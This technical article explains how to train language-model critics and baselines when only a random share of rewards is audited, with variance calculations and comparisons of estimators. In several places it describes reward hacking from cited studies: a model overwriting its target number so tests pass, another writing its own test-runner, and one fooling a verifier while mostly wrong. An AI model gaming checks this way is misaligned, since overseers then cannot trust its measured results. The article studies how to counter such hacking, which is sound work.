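# Learning baselines and critics when only a few rewards are audited

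## Random audits, weighted rewards and the job of a critic

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models often take the score, or reward, from an automatic check, such as a unit test that runs the model's code or a program that compares its answer with a known solution. These checks are inexpensive but sometimes wrong. A human expert or a much stronger checker makes fewer mistakes but costs too much to use on every output, so some schemes check only a small random share of outputs this way and scale up the rewards from that share to account for the rest.

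The scaling keeps the average reward correct but makes individual rewards very uneven, with nearly all of them zero and a few very large. This particularly affects the critic, a second network that many reinforcement learning methods train to predict how much reward is still to come. These methods use the critic's predictions to make the training of the first network less noisy, but under random audits the critic has to learn from the same uneven rewards.

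### Policies, episodes and a budget for checking

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its *policy* is the probability distribution from which it draws the next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, sets out the usual notation, in which the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens:

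$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ for the prompt together with everything before that token. In reinforcement learning terms, $s_t$ is a *state*, $a_t$ is an *action*, and one complete response is an *episode*. The reward is terminal, meaning it arrives once, after the last token. The *return* from a given point is the total reward from that point to the end of the episode, so with a terminal reward it is the same at every token.

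A *proxy reward* is a score that is easy to compute for every output, and a model under training can learn to earn it without doing the task. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two environments where this happens. In one, the model must build an arithmetic expression that hits a target number, and it learns to overwrite the target in its own solution file so that the test passes. In the other, it writes its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader executes that version. A stronger check would catch both tricks but is impractical to run on every output.

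*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much damage a faulty verifier does and how much of it partial checking repairs. The researchers trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint that had those two right and the others wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers added a correction based on reliable labels for every accepted response, correctness reached 97.2%. With labels for a random quarter of them, it still reached 95.2%. This is encouraging for partial checking, though the task is narrow and a quarter is a large share to label.

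An *audit* here means a reliable check of one output, chosen at random with a known probability $p$. In the running example, each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the model is right half of the time. The budget covers audits of one output in a hundred, so $p = 0.01$. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The trainer divides each audited reward by 0.01, so an audited correct answer gets a reward of 100 and every other output gets 0.

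### Why dividing by the audit probability works

The technique is *inverse-probability weighting*, which Li and colleagues trace to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. Let $r$ be the true reward of an output, and let $I$ be 1 if an audit takes place and 0 if not. The training procedure receives $\tilde r = I r / p$. For any fixed output,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid x, y] = p \cdot \frac{r}{p} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = r.$$

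The proof applies to each output separately, so the result also holds on average over the model's outputs. It still holds if $p$ differs between outputs, as long as the trainer knows each $p$ and none is zero. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this result for a gradient estimated from audits. They note that it doesn't cover outputs with no chance of an audit or audits whose labels are systematically wrong.

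They also warn that small audit probabilities produce large weights and noisy estimates. In the running example, the trainer can expect ten audits in a thousand outputs, five of which return a reward of 100. The other 995 outputs get zero. Five of those zeros belong to answers that an auditor found to be wrong, and 990 belong to answers that nobody checked, half of them correct. The average reward is still 0.5, which matches the model's success rate. However, the variance is $0.005 \times 100^2 - 0.5^2 = 49.75$, which is 199 times the variance of 0.25 if every output were audited. Estimating the success rate with a standard error of 0.05 therefore takes 19,900 outputs when the trainer averages the weighted rewards, compared with 100 when every output is audited.

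A training batch can easily contain no nonzero rewards. Li and colleagues used 256 outputs per step in both of their environments. At the rates in the running example, 28% of batches of that size would contain only zero rewards.

A variant, the *corrected proxy reward*, gives every output its proxy reward and, on audited outputs only, adds the true reward minus the proxy reward, with that difference divided by $p$. Its expectation is the true reward by the same argument, since the average correction equals the proxy's error. Suppose the proxy in the running example accepts everything. Then unaudited outputs get 1, audited correct ones also get 1, and an audited wrong one gets $1 + (0 - 1)/0.01 = -99$. Rare large values remain, but they are now negative and fall on wrong outputs instead of correct ones. A more accurate proxy would make such corrections less frequent but no smaller.

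### From rewards to updates

What the trainer wants is a setting of the parameters that makes the expected reward $J(\theta)$ large. For one prompt, $J$ is the sum over all possible responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Only the first factor depends on $\theta$, and its gradient equals $\pi_\theta$ times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient of the whole is again an average over the model's own outputs:

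$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. In practice the trainer samples some responses, computes the parameter change that would make each one more likely, multiplies each change by the response's reward, averages the results, and takes a small step in that direction. Replacing $r$ with $\tilde r$ doesn't change the expectation, because $\tilde r$ averages to $r$ for every response. The policy gradient from audited rewards is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that over many batches it averages to the gradient that full auditing would give.

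With a constant $p$, this update is also equivalent to the obvious one, which discards every unaudited output and uses the audited ones at their plain rewards of 0 and 1. The two sums differ only by a factor of 100, which a change of step size absorbs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research problems, considered the obvious update in its discussion of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes or timesteps but has to do well on all of them. That discussion draws heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors. The paper's point of comparison is an agent that ignores the unlabelled episodes and runs an ordinary algorithm on the rest. The predicted result is "very slow learning", and the goal is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label.

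One of its suggestions was to train a model that predicts the reward and use it on the unlabelled episodes. It added that policy gradient methods with a strong baseline already fit something close to such a predictor.

### Subtracting a baseline

A *baseline* is a number that the trainer subtracts from the return before multiplying. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the policy gradient splits into one term per token, and each token can have its own baseline $b(s_t)$. Subtracting it changes the expected gradient at a state $s$ by the following amount, with a minus sign:

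$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step can take $b(s)$ out of the sum only because it is the same for every action. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds even if $b$ predicts nothing well, so a useless baseline, such as 7 at every state, would also be unbiased.

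Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give a more general condition, under which the baseline may be any function of the states and actions that came before the action in question. A learned baseline breaks this condition if its network has already trained on the return of the episode it is used for, because its output then depends on the action through that return. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy first, with the old network, and refit the network afterwards. They note that in the extreme case, where the network fits the new batch so closely that its predictions match the rewards, the estimated gradient would be zero.

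A baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, as a toy version of the running example shows. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and answers correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, currently 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then $+0.5$ for a correct answer and $-0.5$ for a wrong one, and the true gradient of the success rate is 0.25. With full audits and no baseline, a correct answer contributes 0.5 and a wrong one 0, which average to 0.25 with a variance of 0.0625. With a baseline of 0.5, both kinds of answer contribute exactly 0.25, so the variance is zero.

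If we audit one output in a hundred and use no baseline, one output in 200 contributes 50 and the others contribute nothing, for a variance of 12.44. With the baseline of 0.5, an audited correct answer contributes 49.75, a wrong answer contributes 0.25, and an unaudited correct answer contributes $-0.25$, a small push *away* from the right behaviour. The average is still 0.25, as the proof requires. The variance falls to 12.38, the same reduction of 0.0625 as before. All the remaining variance comes from the random choice of which outputs to audit.

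### The critic

A constant can serve as a baseline, but the expected reward varies between prompts and changes during a response. So the natural baseline is the *state value* $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. In the running example, it might be 0.5 at the prompt, rise to 0.8 after a correct first step and drop to 0.1 after an algebra mistake.

Nobody knows these values, so the trainer fits a network to predict them. This network is the *critic*. It takes a state as input and outputs one number, $V_\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ stands for the critic's own parameters. The simplest way to fit it, and the one Schulman and colleagues used, is to minimise the squared difference between the prediction and the return that followed:

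$$\min_\phi \sum_n \big(V_\phi(s_n) - \hat V_n\big)^2$$

with $\hat V_n$ for the observed return from state $s_n$. Squared error suits the purpose because the single number that minimises it is the mean. At a prompt in the running example the weighted return is 100 with probability 0.005 and 0 otherwise, and the best constant prediction under squared error is 0.5, the true state value. Absolute error would not do here: the number that minimises it is the median, which is 0. So the weighted rewards are, in principle, legitimate targets for a critic, given enough of them.

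The gradient should be multiplied by the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same state, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely and the others less. Schulman and colleagues note that multiplying by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. The trainer has to estimate the advantage, and one estimate is the return minus the critic's prediction. This estimate uses the critic only as a baseline, so the proof above holds however poor the critic's predictions are.

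### Bootstrapping and generalized advantage estimation

The critic has a second use, and this one does reach the noise of the audit lottery. *Bootstrapping* means taking the critic's prediction for a later state in place of the reward that actually came after it. The smallest instance is the *one-step residual*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that arrives directly after action $a_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. With a terminal reward and no discounting, $\gamma = 1$ and $r_t = 0$ until the end, so the residual of every token except the last is the change in the critic's prediction when that token appears. This change estimates the token's advantage before the outcome is known.

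*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed for simulated walking robots, blends this one-step estimate with longer ones by adding up the residuals from the present action onwards with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate bootstraps. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just the first residual. At $\lambda = 1$, with no discounting, the critic's predictions for all later states cancel between neighbouring terms, leaving the return minus $V_\phi(s_t)$, which involves no bootstrapping.

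To see the effect on audited rewards, suppose the model solves a problem correctly in three steps, each treated as one action. The critic predicts 0.5 at the prompt, 0.8 after the first step and 0.9 after the second. The first two residuals are 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is 99.1 if the solution is audited and $-0.9$ otherwise. The estimated advantage of the first step is then as follows.

| $\lambda$ | With an audit | Without an audit | Average over the audit lottery |
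|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 89.8 | −0.42 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 99.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the critic's predictions are exact, the true advantage of the first step is 0.3. All three settings average to 0.3 once we also average over the ways the solution could have continued; the last column covers only this one correct solution. At $\lambda = 1$, this good step gets a small push downward 99 times in 100 and a very large push upward otherwise, and which one it gets has nothing to do with the step. At $\lambda = 0$, it gets 0.3 every time. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the shift in the critic's favour is modest.

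The steady 0.3 is useful only if 0.5 and 0.8 were the right predictions, because for any $\lambda$ below 1 an inaccurate critic biases the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because more samples average noise away, while a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution however many samples it gets. Their critics had many more rewards to learn from than the critic in the running example, where one episode in 200 ends with a reward other than zero. Their simulated robots earned a reward at every timestep, a hundredth of a second apart, and the smallest batch for the walking tasks held 50,000 timesteps.

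Evidence suggests that an update that is correct on average is not enough for good training, even without a critic. Li and colleagues used GRPO, which takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. In their arithmetic environment, one way of weighting random audits gives the same expected update as a full audit, but it ended 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points lower in held-out accuracy than their own scheme for choosing which outputs to audit. Auditing every output that passed the weak check came within about two points of their scheme, so the loss came from the noise of the estimate and the choice of outputs to audit, not from the update being estimated. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), who also worked without a critic in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that frequent audits with small fines beat rare audits with large ones when the expected fine was the same.

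A critic could reduce this noise or make it worse. It can estimate the reward for the 99% of outputs that nobody audits, but it has to learn those estimates from the same noisy rewards. The two-line proof guarantees that the weighted reward is correct on average. However, the gradient is multiplied by an advantage, which is computed from the reward using the critic's fitted network, and the proof includes no assumptions or guarantees about that network.

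## Where to apply the audit weight: critic targets and baselines

A trainer who audits at random has to decide where to put the factor of $1/p$. The critic's regression targets can include it or leave it out. In the policy gradient, it can multiply the reward alone or the reward minus the baseline. All these options are correct on average, but their variances differ by a factor of about two in the running example, and by a factor of about 20 when the success rate is 0.95.

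### Weighted and unweighted targets

Suppose the policy writes $n$ responses to one prompt, each correct with probability $v$, and the critic has to estimate $v$. A real critic pools information from many similar states, but a single prompt is enough to compare the noise in different targets.

If the target is the weighted reward $Ir/p$, the least-squares estimate is the average of all $n$ targets, and its variance is

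$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{v}{p} - v^2\right),$$

which is $49.75/n$ in the running example.

*Audited-only regression* fits the critic on the audited responses alone and uses their plain rewards of 0 and 1. About $pn$ responses remain, each with a variance of $v(1-v)$, so the variance of their average is about

$$\frac{v(1-v)}{pn},$$

or $25/n$ in the running example. (It is somewhat higher if $n$ is so small that the trainer expects only a handful of audits.) At a success rate of 0.95, the weighted targets give $94.1/n$ and audited-only regression gives $4.75/n$.

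The difference comes from the random number of audits. Suppose the success rate is 0.95 and the trainer expects ten audits from a thousand responses, but thirteen occur and all thirteen audited responses are correct. The average of the weighted rewards is then 1.3, which is impossible for a success rate. Audited-only regression divides by the actual number of audits, thirteen, and gets 1. Even if the policy never fails, the weighted average has a variance of $99/n$, while the audited-only average has none.

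Statisticians call the version that divides by the actual total of the weights *self-normalised*. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) compare it with plain weighting for recommender systems that learn from the logs of an older policy. Their weight is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's. These weights average 1, as $I/p$ does, so much of their algebra carries over to audits. They observe that adding a constant to every reward changes the gradient of the plain weighted estimate but not that of the self-normalised one. This explains why the success rate matters so much above. With correct answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0, audited-only regression reduces noise by a factor of about $1/(1-v)$, which is large for prompts the policy nearly always solves and negligible for prompts it nearly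 always fails. Coding them as 0 and $-1$ instead would reverse this pattern, because it would change the noise in the weighted targets but not in audited-only regression.

A trainer can also remove the randomness in the total by auditing a fixed number of randomly chosen responses per batch. Each response still has a known audit probability. But the critic has to fit many different states, and the number of audits near any one of them remains random.

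### When audited episodes are a fair sample

Audited-only regression estimates the average reward of the audited responses, which equals $v$ only if those responses are representative. A constant audit probability guarantees this, and the trainer doesn't need to know the probability. The guarantee fails if the auditor checks suspicious responses more often.

Suppose half of the responses look suspicious and 20% of those are correct, while 80% of the others are. The overall success rate is still 0.5. The trainer audits suspicious responses with probability 0.018 and the rest with probability 0.002, for the same average of 0.01. Among the audited responses, the success rate is

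$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.018 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.002 \times 0.8}{0.01} = 0.26.$$

A critic fitted to these rewards would predict 0.26 where the true value is 0.5. The remedy is to keep the plain rewards as targets and put the weight on the loss, so that each audited response counts $1/p$ times:

$$\min_\phi \sum_{i\,:\,\text{audited}} \frac{1}{p_i}\big(V_\phi(s_i) - r_i\big)^2$$

For a single state, the minimum is at the self-normalised average, which approaches 0.5 as the data grows. This average has a small bias in finite samples because it is a ratio of two random sums, but the bias shrinks with more audits. Like weighted rewards, the formula requires every $p_i$ to be known and above zero.

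An audit probability that depends on the prompt alone is less harmful. At each state the audited continuations are still a fair sample, so the unweighted targets have the right mean there. Prompts that are audited more often do count for more in the loss, which matters if the critic is too small to fit every prompt well.

### The corrected proxy and a common formula

The third candidate target is the corrected proxy reward, $m + I(r-m)/p$, where $m$ is the proxy's score. Its variance follows from a formula that also covers the other two targets. Replace $m$ with any prediction $g(x,y)$ of the reward that doesn't depend on the audit draw:

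$$T_g = g + \frac{I}{p}(r - g)$$

For a fixed response, $I/p$ has mean 1 and variance $(1-p)/p$. So $T_g$ has mean $r$ whatever $g$ is, and its variance from the audit draw is $(r-g)^2(1-p)/p$. Adding the variance of $r$ itself gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(T_g) = v(1-v) + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-g)^2\big].$$

At $p = 0.01$, each unit of squared prediction error adds 99 units of variance. Setting $g = 0$ gives the weighted reward, whose variance is $0.25 + 99 \times 0.5 = 49.75$. Setting $g = v$ gives a variance of $0.25 + 99 \times 0.25 = 25$, the same as audited-only regression. With a binary proxy, the expected squared error is the proxy's error rate. If the proxy is wrong on 5% of responses, the variance is $0.25 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.2$.

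| Target for the critic | Variance at $v = 0.05$ | Variance at $v = 0.5$ | Variance at $v = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 5.0 | 49.75 | 94.1 |
| Plain reward, audited episodes only | 4.75 | 25 | 4.75 |
| Corrected proxy, 5% errors | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Corrected proxy, 50% errors | 49.55 | 49.75 | 49.55 |

Each figure must be divided by $n$. Under these formulas, the corrected proxy beats audited-only regression exactly when its error rate is below $v(1-v)$. This allows up to 25% errors at a success rate of 0.5, but only 4.75% at 0.95. A proxy that is wrong 5% of the time therefore helps a lot when the success rate is near 0.5, but is slightly worse than audited-only regression at 0.05 or 0.95, where always guessing $v$ gives about the same squared error as the proxy.

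### Subtracting the baseline before or after weighting

The same choice comes up in the policy gradient. Training code typically computes an advantage as the reward minus the critic's prediction. A trainer who feeds weighted rewards into such code gets the multiplier

$$\frac{I r}{p} - b,$$

with the baseline subtracted *after* weighting. The alternative is to subtract it *before* weighting:

$$\frac{I}{p}(r - b)$$

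Both forms are unbiased as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action. For a fixed response, $I/p$ averages 1 over the audit draw, so both multipliers average $r - b$, which gives the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline. The two multipliers differ by $b(I/p - 1)$, which has mean zero and comes entirely from the audit draw.

We compare the noise using the second moment of the multiplier, which is the average of its square. Without a baseline, it is $v/p = 50$. Subtracting a perfect baseline of 0.5 after weighting lowers it to $v/p - v^2 = 49.75$, while subtracting it before weighting lowers it to $v(1-v)/p = 25$. At a success rate of 0.95, the second moment is 95 without a baseline, 94.1 with a perfect baseline subtracted after weighting, and 4.75 with it subtracted before.

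In the single-parameter toy policy, subtracting the baseline before weighting reduces the variance from 12.38 to 6.19. Every audited answer then contributes 25, because correct and wrong answers both push the parameter in the right direction, and every unaudited answer contributes zero.

Unaudited answers contribute nothing under this form, so the update is the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline, computed on the audited answers alone. If $p$ is constant, a trainer with no other use for the unaudited answers could skip generating them. The factor of two arises because the baseline in the usual placement pushes down on every unaudited answer to offset the large push from an audited correct one, and the offset is exact only on average.

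The critic learns to predict the same number with any of the three targets, 0.5 in the running example, so its output can be used as the baseline either before or after the audit weight is applied.

### Two cases where subtracting first is worse

Subtracting before weighting also multiplies the baseline's own errors. If $b$ misses the true value by some amount, the second moment rises by the square of that amount after weighting, and by a hundred times as much before weighting. Comparing the two expressions shows that subtracting first gives the lower second moment only if

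$$0 < b < 2v.$$

This range is wide for an easy prompt, but if the policy solves a prompt only 5% of the time, a critic that predicts 0.2 falls outside it. Subtracting the baseline before weighting then gives a second moment of 7, while subtracting it after weighting gives 5.02, so the usual placement is better when the baseline is this inaccurate. Even a perfect baseline helps little on such prompts, lowering the second moment only from 5 to 4.75.

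The other case concerns the gradient itself. The noise in an update depends on the multiplier times the gradient of the log-probability, and the second moment of the multiplier is a good measure only if correct and wrong responses have gradients of similar size. Gupta and colleagues take account of this in the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient. For a policy learning from its own outputs, it is

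$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\, r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]},$$

an average reward in which responses with large gradients count for more. They credit the formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning and derive a version for logged data. A constant audit probability scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the same $b^*$ is optimal for a baseline subtracted before weighting.

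In the toy policy, the formula's baseline can be far from the state value. At a success rate of 0.95, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.05 for a correct answer and $-0.95$ for a wrong one, and the formula gives a baseline of 0.05, while the state value is 0.95. Without any baseline, the variance of the gradient estimate is 0.24. Subtracting 0.95 after weighting raises it to 0.27. Subtracting 0.95 before weighting raises it to 4.07, because a rare audited wrong answer then has both a large gradient and a large multiplier. Subtracting 0.05 before weighting lowers it to 0.22.

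A policy with only two possible answers exaggerates the problem. A language model can be right or wrong in many ways, so there is no reason to expect a nineteenfold difference in gradient size between correct and wrong responses. But the factor of 20 from the multiplier may not carry over to the gradient either. A trainer can check by comparing the average squared gradient of audited correct responses with that of audited wrong ones.

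### What a proxy adds, and when it stops helping

Both placements leave the unaudited responses without any information about their quality. A proxy can supply some. Putting the corrected proxy reward into the policy gradient and subtracting the baseline gives the multiplier $g + I(r-g)/p - b$, with the second moment

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r-g)^2\big].$$

Subtracting the baseline after weighting corresponds to $g = 0$, and subtracting it before corresponds to $g = b$. Unlike a baseline, the prediction $g$ may depend on the whole response, because it appears in two terms that cancel on average for each response separately. Since $g$ can use the finished response, it could be far more accurate than the critic, which predicts from an unfinished one.

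With a perfect baseline and a proxy that errs on 5% of responses, the second moment is 5.2, about a fifth of the best figure without a proxy. It falls further if the errors are all of one kind. Li and colleagues assume that their weak check never rejects a correct response, so they audit only the responses that pass it. If the same holds in the running example, the proxy accepts 55% of responses, and the trainer can use the whole budget to audit $0.01/0.55$ of these, or about one in 55. The variance is then $0.25 + 54 \times 0.05 = 2.95$.

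However, the 5% error rate applies to one moment of training and can change as the policy does. If the policy drifts until half of its responses fool the proxy, the second moment is back at 49.75, the same as with no proxy. The error rate can rise further. The digit-replacement model that Moya and colleagues trained against a faulty verifier ended with nearly all of its responses accepted and only 2.2% correct. If one in a hundred of its responses were audited, the corrected proxy would have a variance of about 96. The weighted reward without the proxy would have a variance of only 2.2, because a policy that is nearly always wrong rarely earns a reward of 100.

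None of this biases the gradient, since the corrected proxy still penalises hacks by the right amount on average. But the penalties are rare and very large, and between audits every hack receives full reward. The gradient also becomes noisier when the correction is most needed.

### Scaling the proxy

The theory of *control variates* suggests a remedy. A control variate is a random quantity whose average is known exactly and which moves together with the quantity of interest. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) gives the standard form. To estimate the mean of $f$ with the help of $h$, average

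$$f - \lambda\big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big),$$

which is unbiased for any fixed number $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ of GAE) and has the variance $\sigma_f^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_h^2 - 2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(f,h)$. If the covariance is small, a large $\lambda$ adds more noise than it removes. The best choice is $\lambda = \operatorname{Cov}(f,h)/\sigma_h^2$.

For audits, $f$ is the weighted reward $Ir/p$ and $h$ is $(I/p - 1)m$, which has mean zero by construction. The corrected proxy reward is the case $\lambda = 1$, which uses the proxy's score $m$ unscaled. Other values scale the score to $\lambda m$ before the correction. For a binary proxy, the best $\lambda$ is the share of accepted responses that are correct, which the audits measure directly. If the proxy accepts everything and half of it is correct, the best $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the variance is 25, no worse than with a constant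 guess. For the digit-replacement policy, the best $\lambda$ is 0.022 and the variance falls from 96 to 2.15.

With the best $\lambda$, using the proxy can't be worse than ignoring it. But estimating $\lambda$ from the same audits it then corrects reintroduces a small bias, so it is safer to estimate it from earlier batches. The estimate will then lag if the policy quickly learns a new hack.

A different repair avoids large values altogether. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) assumes a binary verifier that accepts wrong responses at a known rate $\rho_0$ and rejects correct ones at a known rate $\rho_1$, with $\rho_0 + \rho_1 < 1$. It replaces the verifier's score $m$ with

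$$\frac{m - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

If both error rates are 5%, an accepted response gets 1.06 and a rejected one gets $-0.06$. The variance at a success rate of 0.5 is 0.31, far below 5.2, and audits would only be needed to estimate the two rates. But this method assumes that errors are random. A hack is a response that the verifier accepts every time, so it would always get 1.06, and the policy would learn to produce it. Random audits with a correction don't need this assumption.

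### Doubly robust estimation

The formula $g + I(r-g)/p$ belongs to a family of estimators called *doubly robust*. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, study the version that predicts how well a new policy would do from episodes that an older policy produced. Their estimator starts from importance-weighted rewards and applies control variates, using an approximate model of the environment to reduce variance. It is called doubly robust because the estimate is good if either the model is accurate or the probabilities behind the weights are known.

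In a random audit, the trainer sets the probabilities, so the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the proxy is useless. If the auditors don't complete every requested audit, those probabilities are wrong, but an accurate proxy limits the bias. Suppose the trainer requests audits at a rate of 0.01 and the auditors complete a random 80% of them. The weighted reward then averages 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the proxy wrongly accepts 5% of responses, the corrected proxy averages $0.55 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.51$. Audited-only regression still gives 0.5, but it is biased too if the auditors skip the hardest responses.

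*From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) is about the connection between variance reduction in policy gradients and this kind of off-policy evaluation. Gupta and colleagues show that, for a constant $g$, the doubly robust estimator has the same gradient as an estimator that subtracts a baseline from the reward before weighting. The same is true of BanditNet, an earlier method that optimises the self-normalised estimate by shifting every reward by a constant. For learning, these methods therefore differ only in the constant they use.

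Thomas and Brunskill also argue that a biased estimate is sometimes better than an unbiased one. An estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus its squared bias, so they accept a little bias to reduce variance by dividing by the actual sum of the weights. In their simulations, their new estimators often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude below that of earlier methods. Accepting some bias seems reasonable for a critic's targets, since a critic used purely as a baseline can't bias the gradient.

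Trading audit noise for bias is less attractive for the policy gradient. Suppose the trainer divides the corrections in a batch of 256 responses by the observed audit rate instead of the audit probability, 0.01. About 7.6% of such batches contain no audit and therefore no correction, and the other batches don't make up for them, so the average correction is about 7.6% too small. This consistent bias favours whatever the proxy wrongly accepts, and a policy can learn to exploit it during training, whereas a fixed policy under evaluation can't. Bootstrapping, covered in a later section, also trades audit noise for bias.

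### Does audited-only regression waste data?

With weighted targets and no proxy, unaudited episodes carry no information about the reward, because each has a target of zero whether or not the answer is correct. Audited-only regression therefore loses no reward information by discarding them, even though they are 99% of the episodes. Including them would only add information about how often audits happen, which the trainer already knows, and would cause the extra variance, because the number of audits is random.

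The unaudited episodes do contain useful information if a proxy has scored them. Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning*, face this situation in medicine. They want to learn treatment rules from health records, but finding a patient's true outcome often requires an expert to read the clinical notes. A small set of patients has true outcomes, and a much larger set has only surrogates such as diagnostic codes. Their method has three steps:

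1. A flexible model learns to predict the true outcome from the surrogates and the patient's other data, using the labelled patients.
2. A refitting step adds a linear correction to the predictions, so that errors in the flexible model don't bias the regression that follows.
3. The corrected predictions stand in for the missing outcomes of the unlabelled patients, and the regression for the treatment rule uses those.

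They prove that the result is at least as efficient as using the labelled patients alone, even if the prediction model is wrong. Their setting resembles critic training in when information becomes available. The surrogates appear only after the treatment, so they can help fill in an outcome but can't be inputs to the rule. Likewise, a proxy scores a finished response, while the critic predicts from an unfinished one. But their regressions are linear and their data come from a fixed set of patients, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a neural critic trained while the policy changes.

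Overfitting is a more serious worry. If one response in a hundred is audited, a batch of 256 supplies two or three training examples. Each example covers hundreds of tokens, but they all have the same target, so the extra tokens add little independent information. A large network can memorise these few rewards in a handful of passes. Weighted targets don't avoid this, because their only nonzero values come from the same audited episodes. Memorising a target of 100 also causes a much larger error on similar prompts than memorising a target of 1.

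Memorisation is especially harmful if the trainer subtracts the baseline before weighting. The whole gradient then comes from audited responses, which the critic has trained on, so a perfect fit would leave no gradient. Updating the policy before the critic, as Schulman and colleagues do, avoids this for fresh responses. If the trainer reuses audited responses over several updates, *cross-fitting* helps. Sonabend-W and colleagues use it in their refitting step, where they split the labelled data into parts and predict each part with a model fitted on the others. With cross-fitting, the baseline for an audited response never depends on that response's own reward.

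Keeping audited episodes from earlier batches gives the critic more examples, but their rewards reflect an older policy, so the critic's predictions are somewhat out of date. This increases the variance of the policy gradient estimate but adds no bias as long as the critic is used only as a baseline.

### What training runs have tested

The best training evidence for subtracting a baseline inside the weight comes from recommendation. Gupta and colleagues trained linear policies on simulated user data, in batches of 1,024, and repeated each run 32 times. Plain weighting had by far the highest gradient variance and ended with worse policies. BanditNet had lower variance and better policies, and the variance-minimising baseline did best, at several learning rates. However, the weights in these runs reflected the mismatch between two policies, and every logged action had a reward, so the noise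 was of a different kind from the noise that rare audits create.

Their evaluation results are a reason to be wary of complicated predictions. In simulation, estimates of a policy's value had less error with a well-chosen constant than with a doubly robust estimator that used a fitted reward model. On logs from a fashion retailer, the average relative error was 10.8% for the constant, 11.4% for the doubly robust estimator and 12.8% for plain weighting. The ranking of the first two is uncertain because the spread between estimates was around 3.7 points for each.

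Li and colleagues tested a corrected proxy on a language model in their arithmetic environment. The true reward in their correction included a penalty, so at an audit rate of 0.28, a hack that passed the weak check earned 1.2 if unaudited and $-5.94$ if audited. The correction reduced hacking, as the algebra predicts. They also prove that the correction becomes biased if the trainer then divides by the group's standard deviation, a common step in GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives a similar condition for its own correction, which is exact only before normalisation and clipping.

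Li and colleagues also tried dropping every unaudited group from the policy update. In a single run, this matched their main method on hacking and correctness during training, but responses grew so long that 34.4% of held-out responses gave no answer. They chose which groups to audit by how many responses passed the weak check, so the run is weak evidence about random audits.

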